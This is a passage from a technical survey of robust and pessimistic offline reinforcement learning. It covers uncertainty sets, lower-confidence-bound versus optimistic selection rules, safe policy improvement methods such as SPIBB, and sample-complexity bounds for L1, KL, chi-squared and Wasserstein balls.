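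A penalty formula corresponds to some uncertainty set, for every V, exactly when the penalised average p̂·V − b/γ meets four conditions. It must never fall when a state's value rises, must shift by c when every value shifts by c, must double when all values double, and must be concave in V. A fixed penalty fails the doubling condition. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation can fail the first condition. Suppose one next state has probability 1% and value x > 0, and all the others have value zero. With a penalty of √(0.05 Var), the average is 0.010x and the penalty is 0.022x, so the penalised average falls as the rare good outcome improves.

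The χ² ball, whose worst case resembles this penalty, avoids that problem. Wang and colleagues use the formula

$$\min_{q\in\mathcal P(s,a)}q\cdot V=\max_{\alpha}\left[\hat p\cdot V_\alpha-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V_\alpha)}\right]$$

where V_α replaces every value above α with α. If counting a rare high value in full would lower the result, the maximum over α caps it.

### The case against always being pessimistic

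Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare rules that choose the bandit arm with the highest value of

$$\text{average observed reward}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where n_i is the arm's number of samples. A negative α gives the LCB rule, α = 0 the nominal choice, and a positive α an optimistic rule that prefers arms with few samples. They prove that all these rules have the same worst-case loss up to a logarithmic factor, of order 1/√n for the arm with the fewest samples, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. No rule can do better in the worst case, because the data can't show whether the least-sampled arm is slightly better or slightly worse than the rest.

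The rules behave very differently on particular problems. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good arm has many samples. The optimistic rule does well if all the arms worse than some good arm have many samples, because it can then rule them out. The nominal rule's bound needs both conditions. In simulations with 100 arms, the pessimistic rule performed best when the data came mostly from the best arm or the tenth best, and the optimistic rule performed best when the best arms had hardly any samples.

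Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which its loss is arbitrarily many times that of another rule with a good worst case. But the losses in the proof are tiny. If the less-sampled of the two arms has 100 samples, the neutral rule picks the wrong arm in fewer than one dataset in a million. The result is about ratios, so it doesn't show that a sensible rule must lose much in absolute terms.

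One possible reason they give for preferring pessimism is that it suits more datasets than optimism does. Suppose a random m of k arms have unlimited data and the others have one sample each. The optimistic rule can then have the better bound only if the well-sampled arms are exactly the m worst. With ten arms and m = 5, the probability of this is 1 in 252. With two arms and m = 1, it is 1 in 2, so pessimism has no advantage. This argument compares upper bounds, but simulations showed the same trend. If the data come from people who were trying to do well, good arms are even more likely to have many samples.

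The paper justifies pessimism mainly by a new criterion under which it is nearly optimal. The criterion divides a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the best arm is already known. This ratio stays below a logarithmic factor for the LCB rule but can grow faster for the other two rules. The criterion shows what pessimism is good at, but a planner who worries about missing a good arm with few samples has little reason to adopt that criterion.

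Pessimism is also the wrong choice if the planner wants to limit the suboptimality gap. After five clean trials of the fast mode, the standard mode could be as much as 4 worse than the fast one, and the fast mode as much as 4.5 worse than the standard one. The owner can limit the expected gap to 2.1 by choosing once at random, with a 47% chance of the fast mode. The robust policy maximises the worst value, so it always chooses the standard mode and risks a gap of 4. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) develops a related method for planners with a posterior, which minimises a bound on the gap directly and allows randomised choices. The paper reports better guarantees and results than earlier Bayesian methods that maximise a lower bound.

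The argument for pessimism is weaker still if the planner can keep learning. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) shows that the optimistic rule then has the best possible worst-case rate. In its hard case for the LCB rule, the least-sampled arm is the best and all the other arms have fixed rewards. A pessimistic planner can keep choosing a familiar arm indefinitely, because that arm's fixed rewards never lower its estimated value. Ni and colleagues tested a learning policy without explicit pessimism on 33 benchmark datasets. It performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods overall and did particularly well on low-quality datasets.

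At the other extreme, the data may come from an expert. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* shows that if the coverage coefficient C is 1, the LCB policy's gap falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N. The data then contain only optimal actions, and the penalties keep the planner from choosing anything else. But in a bandit with C below 2, choosing the arm with the most samples, without looking at any rewards, has a better rate. If each of 100 samples has a 70% chance of coming from the best arm, this simpler rule fails in fewer than one in 6,000 datasets. The LCB rule can't achieve the best rate for every C unless it is tuned to the range C is in. With several contexts (states that the planner's actions don't influence), it achieves the best rate for every C without this tuning.

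### Improving on an existing policy

Many planners already have a policy in use and mainly want to avoid replacing it with a worse one. The obvious test accepts a new policy only if its worst value over the uncertainty set is at least the old policy's best value over the set. This test is safe when the set contains the true model, but it can reject clear improvements.

Petrik and colleagues give an example with two decisions. At the first, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline policy, and this is known exactly. After that both policies do the same thing, with an uncertain result of either +10 or −10. The new policy's worst return is therefore −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the new policy fails the test. But whichever model is true, both policies face the same one, and the new policy is better by 1. (These are the paper's own units, and rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to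 1 would not change the comparison.)

Their solution is to compare the two policies model by model and maximise the smallest improvement:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{M\in\mathcal P}\;\bigl[V_M(\pi)-V_M(\pi_B)\bigr]$$

Here π_B is the baseline policy, V_M is the value in model M and 𝒫 is the uncertainty set. The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the set contains the true model, the best policy is therefore no worse than the baseline.

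The best policy may need to randomise. In another of the paper's examples, one action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first of two possible models and by 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them by a fair coin flip guarantees an average improvement of one half in either model.

Solving this problem is NP-hard even if the set is rectangular, and so is finding the worst model for a given policy. A model that lowers the new policy's return may also lower the baseline's, so the worst case can't be chosen one step at a time. Petrik and colleagues prove this by reduction from satisfiability, the problem of choosing truth values that make a logical formula true. The model's transitions encode the truth values. One policy's return depends on whether those values satisfy the formula, and the other's depends on whether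 each variable has the same value everywhere it appears.

The problem becomes easy if the transitions under the baseline are known exactly, because the baseline's value is then the same in every model and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. Their approximate algorithm therefore sets the radius to zero for every action the baseline takes, keeps the other radii, and solves the robust MDP. They argue that the data often come from the baseline, so these transitions are well estimated, and that errors in them tend to affect both policies alike. Neither argument proves that the resulting policy is safe.

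They tested the algorithm on two problems. The first was a model of customers using a website, with 36 states and four actions. The baseline was optimal for a simpler model that ignored the customer's satisfaction. Averaged over 40 runs, the algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, when the nominal policy could be much worse than the baseline. The algorithm worked well even though the data came from random actions and not from the baseline, which meant the first argument for it didn't apply.

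The second problem was that of the energy trader with a battery, and its baseline used three price levels instead of ten. The algorithm was best at most sample sizes, but each result averages only five runs. Because both experiments report averages, neither shows how often the algorithm returns a policy worse than the baseline.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) uses the baseline more directly. Its method, SPIBB, uses the nominal model for state-action pairs with more than m samples and keeps the baseline's probabilities for all others. Suppose the baseline chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third has too few samples. The new policy keeps the third action's probability at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the first two has the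 higher value in the nominal model. Repeating this step in every state and recomputing the values gives the best policy that the rule allows.

With probability at least 1−δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\log\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}}-\bigl[\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_B)\bigr]$$

after conversion from rewards between −R and R. Unlike the nominal policy's uniform bound, this depends on a threshold the planner chooses and not on the smallest count in the dataset. But the threshold has to be very large for the guarantee to mean much. In the running example at γ = 0.9, the first term falls to 1 only when m reaches 1.1 million. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 10 and 20. On a grid where no return exceeds 1, their formula with m = 20 and δ = 0.05 allows a shortfall of more than 100. The evidence for safety at these thresholds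 therefore comes from the experiments.

The experimental evidence for SPIBB is fairly strong. The experiments used a 5×5 grid with a reward only at the goal, generated 100,000 datasets for each setting, and measured both the average return and the average over the worst 1% of runs. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. The nominal policy beat the baseline on average but did very badly in its worst runs, even with large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the datasets contained only one or two samples of them. SPIBB matched or beat the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, except that it fell slightly below with low thresholds and datasets of ten trajectories.

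The robust policy did worse than the nominal one even on average. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful, and did not head for the goal. This is unsurprising because the L1 balls were so large. With 25 states and 100 samples, the radius from earlier lets the worst case move about 35% of the probability at every step, and the goal is at least eight steps away. The experiment shows how badly L1 balls can do with small datasets, but it didn't test the smaller sets described in the last two sections.

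A reward penalty did as well as SPIBB on average, but only with a carefully chosen coefficient. A coefficient of 0.003 worked well, but at 0.002 the policy behaved like the nominal one, and at 0.004 it began to avoid the goal. Even the best coefficient produced some disastrous policies from small datasets.

Laroche and colleagues left Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm out of their experiments because the baseline took each action some of the time. Setting the radius to zero for the baseline's actions would therefore have removed all the uncertainty and left the nominal policy. They also report that the safety test for the robust and penalised policies failed every time, so they tested these policies without it.

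SPIBB's advantage depends on the quality of the baseline. In random MDPs with 50 states and a poor baseline, the nominal policy and the reward penalty both did better than SPIBB and were safe enough, while SPIBB was too cautious with little data. With a nearly optimal baseline, only SPIBB avoided large losses in the worst runs. SPIBB can't do much better than the baseline on actions with few samples, so it shares the robust policy's weakness when the baseline rarely or never takes a good action.

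Later work relaxes the method's requirements:

- Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a limit on how far the policy may move from the baseline, which tightens as the local uncertainty grows. The method keeps a safety guarantee and is less cautious.
- Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate an unknown baseline from the data. They prove a guarantee relative to the true baseline and find little loss of performance.
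- *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the data requirement by using known relationships between transition probabilities, and finds the smallest threshold that its guarantee allows by binary search.

All these methods assume that the baseline is acceptable. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption by combining SPIBB with a robust model. They build an uncertainty set by putting a Hoeffding interval around each transition probability. For each action, they then compute the worst-case probability, over this set, of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. They exclude actions for which this probability is too low and run SPIBB on the rest, using the nominal model to compare their estimated returns. On four benchmarks this usually improved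 both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

The planner must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The safety check also covers only the risk from the current state onward, assuming the safest choices afterwards, so small risks can add up. If the required probability of staying safe is 95%, the check allows two successive actions that each carry a 4% risk, although the chance of staying safe through both is only 92%.

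## What happens if the radius is held fixed as data grow?

With a fixed radius, more data bring the planner's policy closer to the best robust policy for that radius, but that robust policy may still be well short of optimal for the system that produced the data. The planner accepts this loss in exchange for protection against differences like those between hospitals A and B, described earlier, or between a robot and its simulator.

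The sampled model is the one that generated the data, and the deployed model is the one the policy will face. Suppose the planner believes that each transition vector differs between the two models by at most η in L1 distance, and therefore uses a ball of radius η regardless of the number of samples.

### The permanent loss and the statistical loss

Let V(π) be a policy's value in the sampled model and R(π) its lowest value over the balls of radius η around the sampled model. The planner can only put the balls around the nominal model, and obtains a policy π̂. Let π_η be the policy with the highest R, which the planner would find with unlimited data. The sampled model lies at the centre of its own balls, so V(π̂) is at least R(π̂), and

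$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\bigl[V(\pi^*)-R(\pi_\eta)\bigr]+\bigl[R(\pi_\eta)-R(\hat\pi)\bigr]$$

The left bracket doesn't depend on the data. Since R(π_η) is at least R(π*), the bracket is at most the optimal policy's worst-case drop in value, and Lobel and Parr's limit bounds that drop.

The right bracket shrinks as the nominal model approaches the sampled one. To see how fast, write the worst case over an L1 ball in the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use:

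$$\min_{q}\,q\cdot V=\max_{\alpha}\left[\,p\cdot V_\alpha-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,(\alpha-\min V)\right]$$

Here p is the centre of the ball, V_α again caps every value at α, and α runs from the lowest to the highest value. The centre appears only in p·V_α, so moving it by β changes the worst case by at most β/2 times the range of V. This error accumulates over the effective horizon and affects both π_η and π̂, so the right bracket is at most γβ/(1−γ) times the range of the robust values.

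A fixed radius also limits that range. From any state, the worst case can send a share η/2 of the probability to the worst state. If M and m are the highest and lowest robust values, then M ≤ 1 + γ[(1−η/2)M + (η/2)m], and rearranging gives M − m ≤ 1/(1−γ+γη/2). Shi and colleagues prove a slightly looser version. Putting the pieces together,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\eta/2)}\left(\frac{\eta}{2}+\beta\right)$$

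The η/2 term is the permanent loss, and the β term is the statistical loss. The table uses the L1 sampling radius β from the running example and η = 0.02, which allows one percentage point of probability to move.

| Samples per pair (n) | β | Statistical, γ = 0.9 | Permanent, γ = 0.9 | Statistical, γ = 0.99 | Permanent, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 4.2 | 0.83 | 253 | 50 |
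| 100,000 | 0.016 | 1.3 | 0.83 | 80 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 25 | 50 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 50 |

The permanent part is the larger one once β falls below η/2, whatever the discount factor. Here that takes about 258,000 samples per pair.

These are upper limits. The permanent loss is zero if the best robust policy is also optimal in the sampled model, but it can be large. Suppose a machine earns 1 per period and never breaks down in the sampled model, and the owner could instead rent it out for a guaranteed 0.6 per period. At γ = 0.99, running it is worth 100 and renting it out is worth 60. With η = 0.02, the worst case is a 1% chance of breaking down each period, which lowers the value of running it to 50. The robust policy therefore rents the machine out and loses 40 in the sampled model, even with unlimited data. If the deployed machine does have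 that 1% chance of breaking down, renting it out is better by 10.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) proves a general version of this last comparison. It shows that the optimal policy for the sampled model can have a worst-case value below the robust policy's by an amount proportional to 1/(1−γ), the largest order possible. The proof needs only two models in the uncertainty set.

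For other distances, Yang and colleagues bound the permanent loss by converting the radius to L1. A χ² ball of radius ρ lies within an L1 distance of √ρ from its center, and a KL ball of radius k lies within √(2k). A KL radius of 0.0002 therefore causes no more permanent loss than an L1 radius of 0.02.

### How many samples the statistical part needs

Most research on fixed radii covers only the right bracket, the shortfall in robust value R(π_η) − R(π̂). The table lists how many samples N are enough to bring this shortfall below ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The radius in total variation is σ = η/2, and p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the sampled model. All three papers assume that the planner can sample every state-action pair equally often.

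| Ball | Panaganti and Kalathil | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius σ | S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | S²A/(σ²(1−γ)⁴ε²) | SA/((1−γ)² max{1−γ, σ} ε²) |
| χ², radius ρ | S²A(1+ρ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | S²A(1+ρ)²/((√(1+ρ)−1)²(1−γ)⁴ε²) | SA(1+ρ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| KL, radius k | exponential in 1/(1−γ) | S²A/(k²p_min²(1−γ)⁴ε²) | not covered |

For comparison, learning an ordinary optimal policy takes N of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²).

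The exponential factor in Panaganti and Kalathil's KL bound exceeds e²⁰, or 485 million, at γ = 0.9. Yang and colleagues showed that this factor is an artifact of the proof. Their own bounds grow without limit as the radius approaches zero, even though the problem then reduces to ordinary planning. They attribute this to their proof too, which has to cover a range of auxiliary variables that becomes infinite as the radius vanishes. For small radii, they suggest a bound like the one above, with one term for the radius and another for sampling error.

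Shi and colleagues use the absorbing-state argument described above to remove one factor of S from the earlier results. For total variation, they also prove a lower bound that, for small enough ε, matches their upper bound up to constant and logarithmic factors over nearly the whole range of radii.

The constants are again large. In the running example with η = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the simple bound above needs 176,000 samples per pair to bring the statistical part down to 1. Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem needs 94 million, Shi and colleagues' needs 2.6 billion, and Yang and colleagues' needs about 100 billion.

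A planner with plenty of data can estimate the statistical error directly instead. Yang and colleagues prove that, for L1, χ² and KL balls, the estimated robust value of a fixed policy is asymptotically normal, meaning that √n times its error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. The proof linearises the robust Bellman equation around its solution. The one-step sampling errors are approximately normal, and they propagate through the horizon under the worst-case transitions as they would under ordinary ones. The linearisation requires that no two states have the same robust value. Extending the result to the best robust value also requires every state to have a single best action, so that the planner eventually identifies the right policy and the fixed-policy result applies.

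This gives a 95% confidence interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In simulations with random MDPs of 20 states and 10 actions, coverage approached 95% as n grew. The result can fail for L1 balls that link the actions within a state, because the robust Bellman equation then has kinks.

### Why the distance matters

Suppose a machine earns 1 per period and breaks down 0.1% of the time in the sampled model, and the owner wants protection against a breakdown rate of up to 2%. All three distances can provide this protection with a suitable radius. At γ = 0.99, each then gives a robust value of 33.6, but the sampling error differs. The table shows the approximate standard error of the estimated value after 10,000 samples.

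| Ball | Radius | Rise in worst-case rate per unit rise in estimated rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary value, 91) | 0 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Total variation | 0.019 | 1 | 0.35 |
| KL | 0.041 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| χ² | 0.36 | 10.5 | 3.7 |

Total variation adds 1.9 percentage points to the estimated rate, whatever that rate is, so it doesn't magnify the sampling error. It also shortens the machine's worst-case life, so an error in the rate affects fewer periods of income. Estimating the robust value therefore takes about 54 times fewer samples than estimating the ordinary value to the same precision.

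A χ² ball adds √(ρq(1−q)) to an estimated rate q. This term is steep near zero, so a small error in a rare event's probability becomes a large error in the worst-case rate. Estimating the χ² value takes about twice as many samples as estimating the ordinary value, and 110 times as many as estimating the total variation value.

The general results follow the same pattern. Under total variation, the sample requirement matches that of ordinary learning while σ is below 1−γ, then falls in proportion to 1/σ. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is a tenth of the ordinary requirement. Under χ², Shi and colleagues prove that a radius of about 1 requires on the order of 1/(1−γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning, or roughly 100 times as many at γ = 0.99. For very large radii, the requirement grows in proportion to the radius. In between, their upper and lower bounds differ by powers of 1/(1−γ), so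 the exact dependence is unknown.

Yang and colleagues concluded that, when the radius is large, learning a robust policy can take fewer samples than learning an ordinary one under both total variation and χ² distances. They based this partly on lower bounds that fall as the radius grows, but a low lower bound doesn't prove that few samples are enough. Their conclusion turned out to be right for total variation but wrong for χ², at least at radii around 1 and at very large radii.

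"Easier to learn" also has a narrow meaning here. A large total variation radius reduces the number of samples needed because it makes much of the information in them irrelevant to the robust policy. At σ = 1, that policy just maximises immediate reward, so the planner needs no data to find it.

The planner should choose the distance based mainly on the kind of change it describes. The χ² and KL balls in these papers, and Yang and colleagues' L1 balls, exclude any transition that is impossible in the sampled model. For example, if the simulated machine never breaks down, these sets offer no protection against breakdowns in the real machine.

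### KL balls and the rarest transition

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (November 2026) gives upper and lower bounds for every KL radius k. Up to constants and logarithms, the upper bound for k ≤ 1 is

$$N=\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left[\min\left\{e^{2k/p_{\min}},\;1+\frac{2\sqrt{k}}{p_{\min}},\;\frac{2}{p_{\min}}\right\}+\frac{\sqrt{k}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

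When the radius k is below both (1−γ)² and p_min, the bracket is of constant order, so the requirement is the same as for ordinary learning. At γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01, this holds for k up to 0.0001, which corresponds to an L1 distance of at most 0.014.

For radii from 1−γ up to log(1/p_min), the lower bound is the ordinary requirement multiplied by the largest of 1, keᵏ/(1−γ) and k²(1−γ)/p_min. At γ = 0.99 with k = 1 and p_min = 0.01, the multiplier is about 270, ignoring constants. Lowering p_min, the probability of the rarest transition, to one in a million raises the multiplier to 10,000. Like χ², KL can therefore make a robust policy much harder to learn than an ordinary one. The cause is similar because the worst case magnifies a rare transition whose probability is poorly estimated from the data.

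When k exceeds log(1/p_min), the worst case can put all the probability on any possible next state, because doing so for a state that had probability p gives a KL divergence of log(1/p). The worst case then depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. The result is exact once the planner has seen each possible transition, which takes N of order SA/p_min. In the running example, if every transition probability is at least 1%, about 830 samples per pair reveal all 200 transitions with 95% probability.

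The paper's tables still have a gap between the upper and lower bounds, although its conclusion describes that gap as closed. If γ = 0.99, p_min is one in 100,000 and k is just below 0.01, the upper bound is about 10,000 times the lower one.

### States that the data rarely reach

With a fixed radius, the planner may need data from states that the sampled system hardly ever visits. Suppose a robot enters a dangerous area only after five slips in a row, and each slip has probability 1% in the simulator. The simulated robot then reaches the area once in ten billion attempts. If the planner allows for slips up to 51% of the time, the robot reaches it about once in 29 attempts in the worst case, so the robust policy needs to include good actions for that area.

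The papers above avoid this difficulty by sampling every state-action pair directly. For existing datasets, Shi and colleagues replace SA in their bounds with 1/μ, where μ is the smallest share of the data that any pair receives. If one of the running example's 20 pairs accounts for only one sample in 10,000, the bound on N rises 500-fold. The shrinking-radius theorem requires data only on the pairs that the optimal policy visits in the true model.

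The problem is worst for a planner who learns by acting in the sampled system. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce the supremal visitation ratio, which measures the mismatch between the states visited under the sampled and the shifted dynamics. They prove that learning can take exponentially many episodes if the ratio is unbounded. If it is bounded, their algorithm learns a robust policy for total variation, KL or χ² balls by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions, and its dependence on the ratio is optimal. Earlier work on total variation balls assumed a zero-reward failure state that the system never leaves. The worst case then always moves probability towards that state, where the planner has nothing to learn.

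### Allowing for sampling error and a shift together

A ball of radius η around the nominal model doesn't fully protect against a shift of η, because the nominal model is wrong by up to β. Enlarging every sampling ball by η fixes this. By the triangle inequality, balls of radius η + β(s,a) contain the deployed model with probability at least 1−δ, so the robust value is again a valid lower bound. With η = 0.02, the radius is 0.18 for a state-action pair with 1,000 samples and 0.025 for one with a million.

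Suppose a machine breaks down 0.1% of the time, but 1,000 samples contain no breakdowns. The deployed machine breaks down 1.1% of the time, a shift of 0.02 in L1 distance. At γ = 0.99, a ball of radius 0.02 around the estimate gives a robust value of 50, which is higher than the deployed machine's actual value of 48. The combined radius gives a robust value of 10, which is very pessimistic but a valid lower bound.

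The suboptimality gap in the deployed model is then at most γ(η+β)/(1−γ)², the bound given earlier for a changed system. The part that remains with unlimited data is about twice the one derived above, because the deployed model and the worst-case model can lie on opposite sides of the sampled one. The formula can also be used to decide when to stop collecting data. Once β = η, which takes about 65,000 samples per pair for η = 0.02, unlimited further data would only halve the bound, from 3.6 to 1.8 at γ = 0.9.

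KL and χ² radii can't be added this way because neither divergence obeys the triangle inequality. The planner can convert both radii to L1 and add those, but then loses the milder treatment of rare events that made KL attractive.

The allowed shift has to come from outside the dataset. A hospital could compare pairs of other hospitals, or an engineer could measure how much friction varies between robots. Estimating the shift from the new hospital's own records doesn't help, because a ball around the new hospital's estimate is always smaller than a ball around the old estimate that allows for the measured difference. Panaganti and Kalathil tried 16 radii on a grid game with slippery ice and tested each policy in versions with different amounts of random movement. A radius of 1.2 did best across all of them. They call the distance total variation, which can't exceed 1, so 1.2 is probably an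 L1 radius. Choosing a radius this way is reasonable if the tests resemble the conditions after deployment, but it gives no guarantee for other conditions.

### What goes wrong when a planner uses the wrong theorem

Papers on fixed radii call a policy "ε-optimal" when its shortfall in robust value is at most ε. This does not mean that the robust policy converges to the optimal one, because a policy can have a small shortfall and a large suboptimality gap. For the owner who rents out the machine, the shortfall is zero and the gap is 40.

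The opposite mistake is to expect a radius that only covers sampling error to protect against changes in the system. In the running example, a million samples per pair shrink β to 0.005, so the worst case can raise a breakdown rate by only a quarter of a percentage point. As the data grow, the robust policy becomes an ordinary optimal policy for the sampled system, so a planner who collects more data to be safe in a different system ends up with less protection.

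Inserting a shrinking radius into a fixed-radius bound also gives a meaningless result. Yang and colleagues' L1 bound is proportional to 1/(η√n) for small η. If the planner sets η equal to the sampling radius 5.08/√n, the factors of √n cancel, and for γ = 0.9 the bound stays at about 1,100 however much data is collected, even though no value exceeds 10. The shrinking-radius theorem shows that the gap does go to zero in this case. The fixed-radius bound fails to show this because it is applied at radii for which its proof breaks down.

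## Does the argument survive in continuous state spaces and with learned models?

The argument that turns a radius into a bound on the suboptimality gap still holds in continuous state spaces, but the L1 ball is no longer useful. Its radius depends on how often the data contain the same state-action pair, and a system whose state is a position, a temperature or a price almost never returns to exactly the same state. Nearly every pair therefore has at most one sample, and its radius stays at the maximum of 2.

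More samples of a single pair wouldn't help either. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines the total variation distance, half the L1 distance, as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The event that the next state is one of the n values already observed has probability 1 under the estimate and 0 under a continuous true distribution, so the L1 distance is 2 for every n. KL balls have the same problem, because a KL ball around a discrete nominal distribution excludes every continuous one (*Distributionally Robust Learning*, 2021).

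The planner could divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as a state, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten intervals per coordinate, three coordinates give 1,000 cells and six give a million. For 1,000 cells, two actions and γ = 0.9, the containment bound requires 11 million samples per state-action pair, or 22 billion in all, for a gap of 1.

### Measuring how far probability has to move

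The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, where moving a probability x over a distance y takes xy units of work. If one distribution puts everything at 0 and another puts everything at 0.01, their L1 distance is 2 but their Wasserstein distance is 0.01. Weed and Bach (2017) point out in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that the Wasserstein distance generally stays finite for the discrete estimates for which KL is infinite. It is measured in the units of the state space, so if states include both positions and velocities, the planner has to decide how a metre compares with a metre per second.

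The same distance is also the largest difference between the two distributions' expected values of any function whose slope is at most 1. If two next-state distributions are within θ of each other and the value function V has slope at most L, their expected next values differ by at most Lθ. The rest of the argument can proceed as before, with Lθ replacing the L1 ball's bound of β/2 times the range of V.

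The harder part is making θ small. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved the finite-sample bounds that most later work uses. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates them. If the true distribution has thin enough tails, the average distance between it and the estimate shrinks like 1/√n in one dimension, 1/√n times a logarithm in two, and n^(−1/d) in d dimensions when d > 2. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) adds that this rate can't be improved in general.

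The rate is slow because all the probability has to move to a sample point, and n points leave wide gaps in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the next state is uniform on a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Even if 1,000 sample points were placed perfectly, the average distance to the nearest one would be at least 0.21. With a million points, it would be at least 0.065. Halving the radius takes 4 times as much data in one dimension, 8 times in three and 64 times in six.

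As with the L1 ball, requiring the set to contain the true distribution is stricter than the planner needs, because it protects every function with a limited slope. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) makes this point about single decisions. If the true distribution is continuous and the possible loss functions form a smooth parametric family, a radius of order √(log d/n) can preserve the guarantee. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) credits Blanchet and coauthors with the first rule that gave a radius of order 1/√n. That rule's guarantee is only asymptotic, and the paper seeks guarantees for any sample size and dimension. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) also obtains finite-sample results that avoid the slow rate.

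These results don't carry over directly to MDPs, because they assume a family of loss functions fixed in advance, while the robust value function depends on the data. The absorbing-state argument used earlier to handle this dependence takes a union bound over all states, so it would need another step in a continuous space, which has infinitely many states.

### From the Wasserstein radius to the gap

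Neufeld and Sester (2025), in *Bounding the difference between the values of robust and non-robust Markov decision*, problems, prove the counterpart of the main bound. They put a Wasserstein ball of radius θ around the nominal model's next-state distribution for every state and action. In the notation used here, where V(π*) is the optimal policy's true value and R(π_R) is the robust policy's robust value, their result is

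$$V(\pi^*)-R(\pi_R)\;\le\;\frac{2L_r\,\theta\,(1+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}$$

They write the fraction as a double sum, which adds up to this. Under containment, the right-hand side also bounds the suboptimality gap.

The theorem assumes containment, a closed and bounded action set, and a nominal model that varies continuously with the state and action. It also assumes that the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of change in the state, action or next state, and that the true next-state distribution moves by at most L_P, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the state or action. L_P must be below 1/γ.

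The proof first uses these limits to bound the slope of the optimal value function. The true and worst-case distributions can be up to 2θ apart, so the one-step error is at most 2θ times the slope of the reward plus discounted next value. That slope is at most L_r(1+γ)/(1−γL_P), and adding the errors over the horizon gives the remaining factor of 1/(1−γ).

L_P describes whether the system brings nearby states together or drives them apart. The table gives the bound for θ = 0.01 and L_r = 1.

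| L_P | Bound at γ = 0.9 (max. value 10) | Bound at γ = 0.99 (max. value 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (next state doesn't depend on the current one) | 0.38 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 398 |

When L_P is well below 1, the effect of a one-step error fades quickly, and the bound has only one factor of the effective horizon. At L_P = 1 it has two, as in the finite case. The finite result is nearly a special case of this bound. If any two distinct states are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is half the L1 distance, and the bound becomes β(1+γ)/(1−γ)². This is about twice the earlier γβ/(1−γ)² because the reward here may also depend on the next state.

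The condition on L_P becomes stricter as γ approaches 1, allowing values up to 1.11 at γ = 0.9 but only 1.01 at γ = 0.99. For example, a coasting drone might change its position at each step by its velocity times 0.1 seconds. If position is measured in metres and velocity in metres per second, one step can increase the distance between two states by 5%, so the theorem covers the drone at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. Measuring velocity in decimetres per second would reduce the increase to 0.5%, but velocity errors would then count ten times as much towards θ.

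Neufeld and Sester stress that their bound doesn't depend on the dimension d. That is true for a fixed radius θ, but the θ one can justify from data does depend on d. The bound is proportional to θ, and when d is above two, θ shrinks like n^(−1/d), so the number of samples n needed to reach a target gap ε grows like 1/ε^d. Their numerical example doesn't test this, since it is a betting game on ten coin tosses with 11 states, a discount factor of 0.45 and the true distribution at the centre of the set.

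The theorem also assumes that the nominal model is given at every state. A better distance doesn't provide observations for states missing from the data, so the planner needs a way to apply data from one state to another.

### One disturbance for every state

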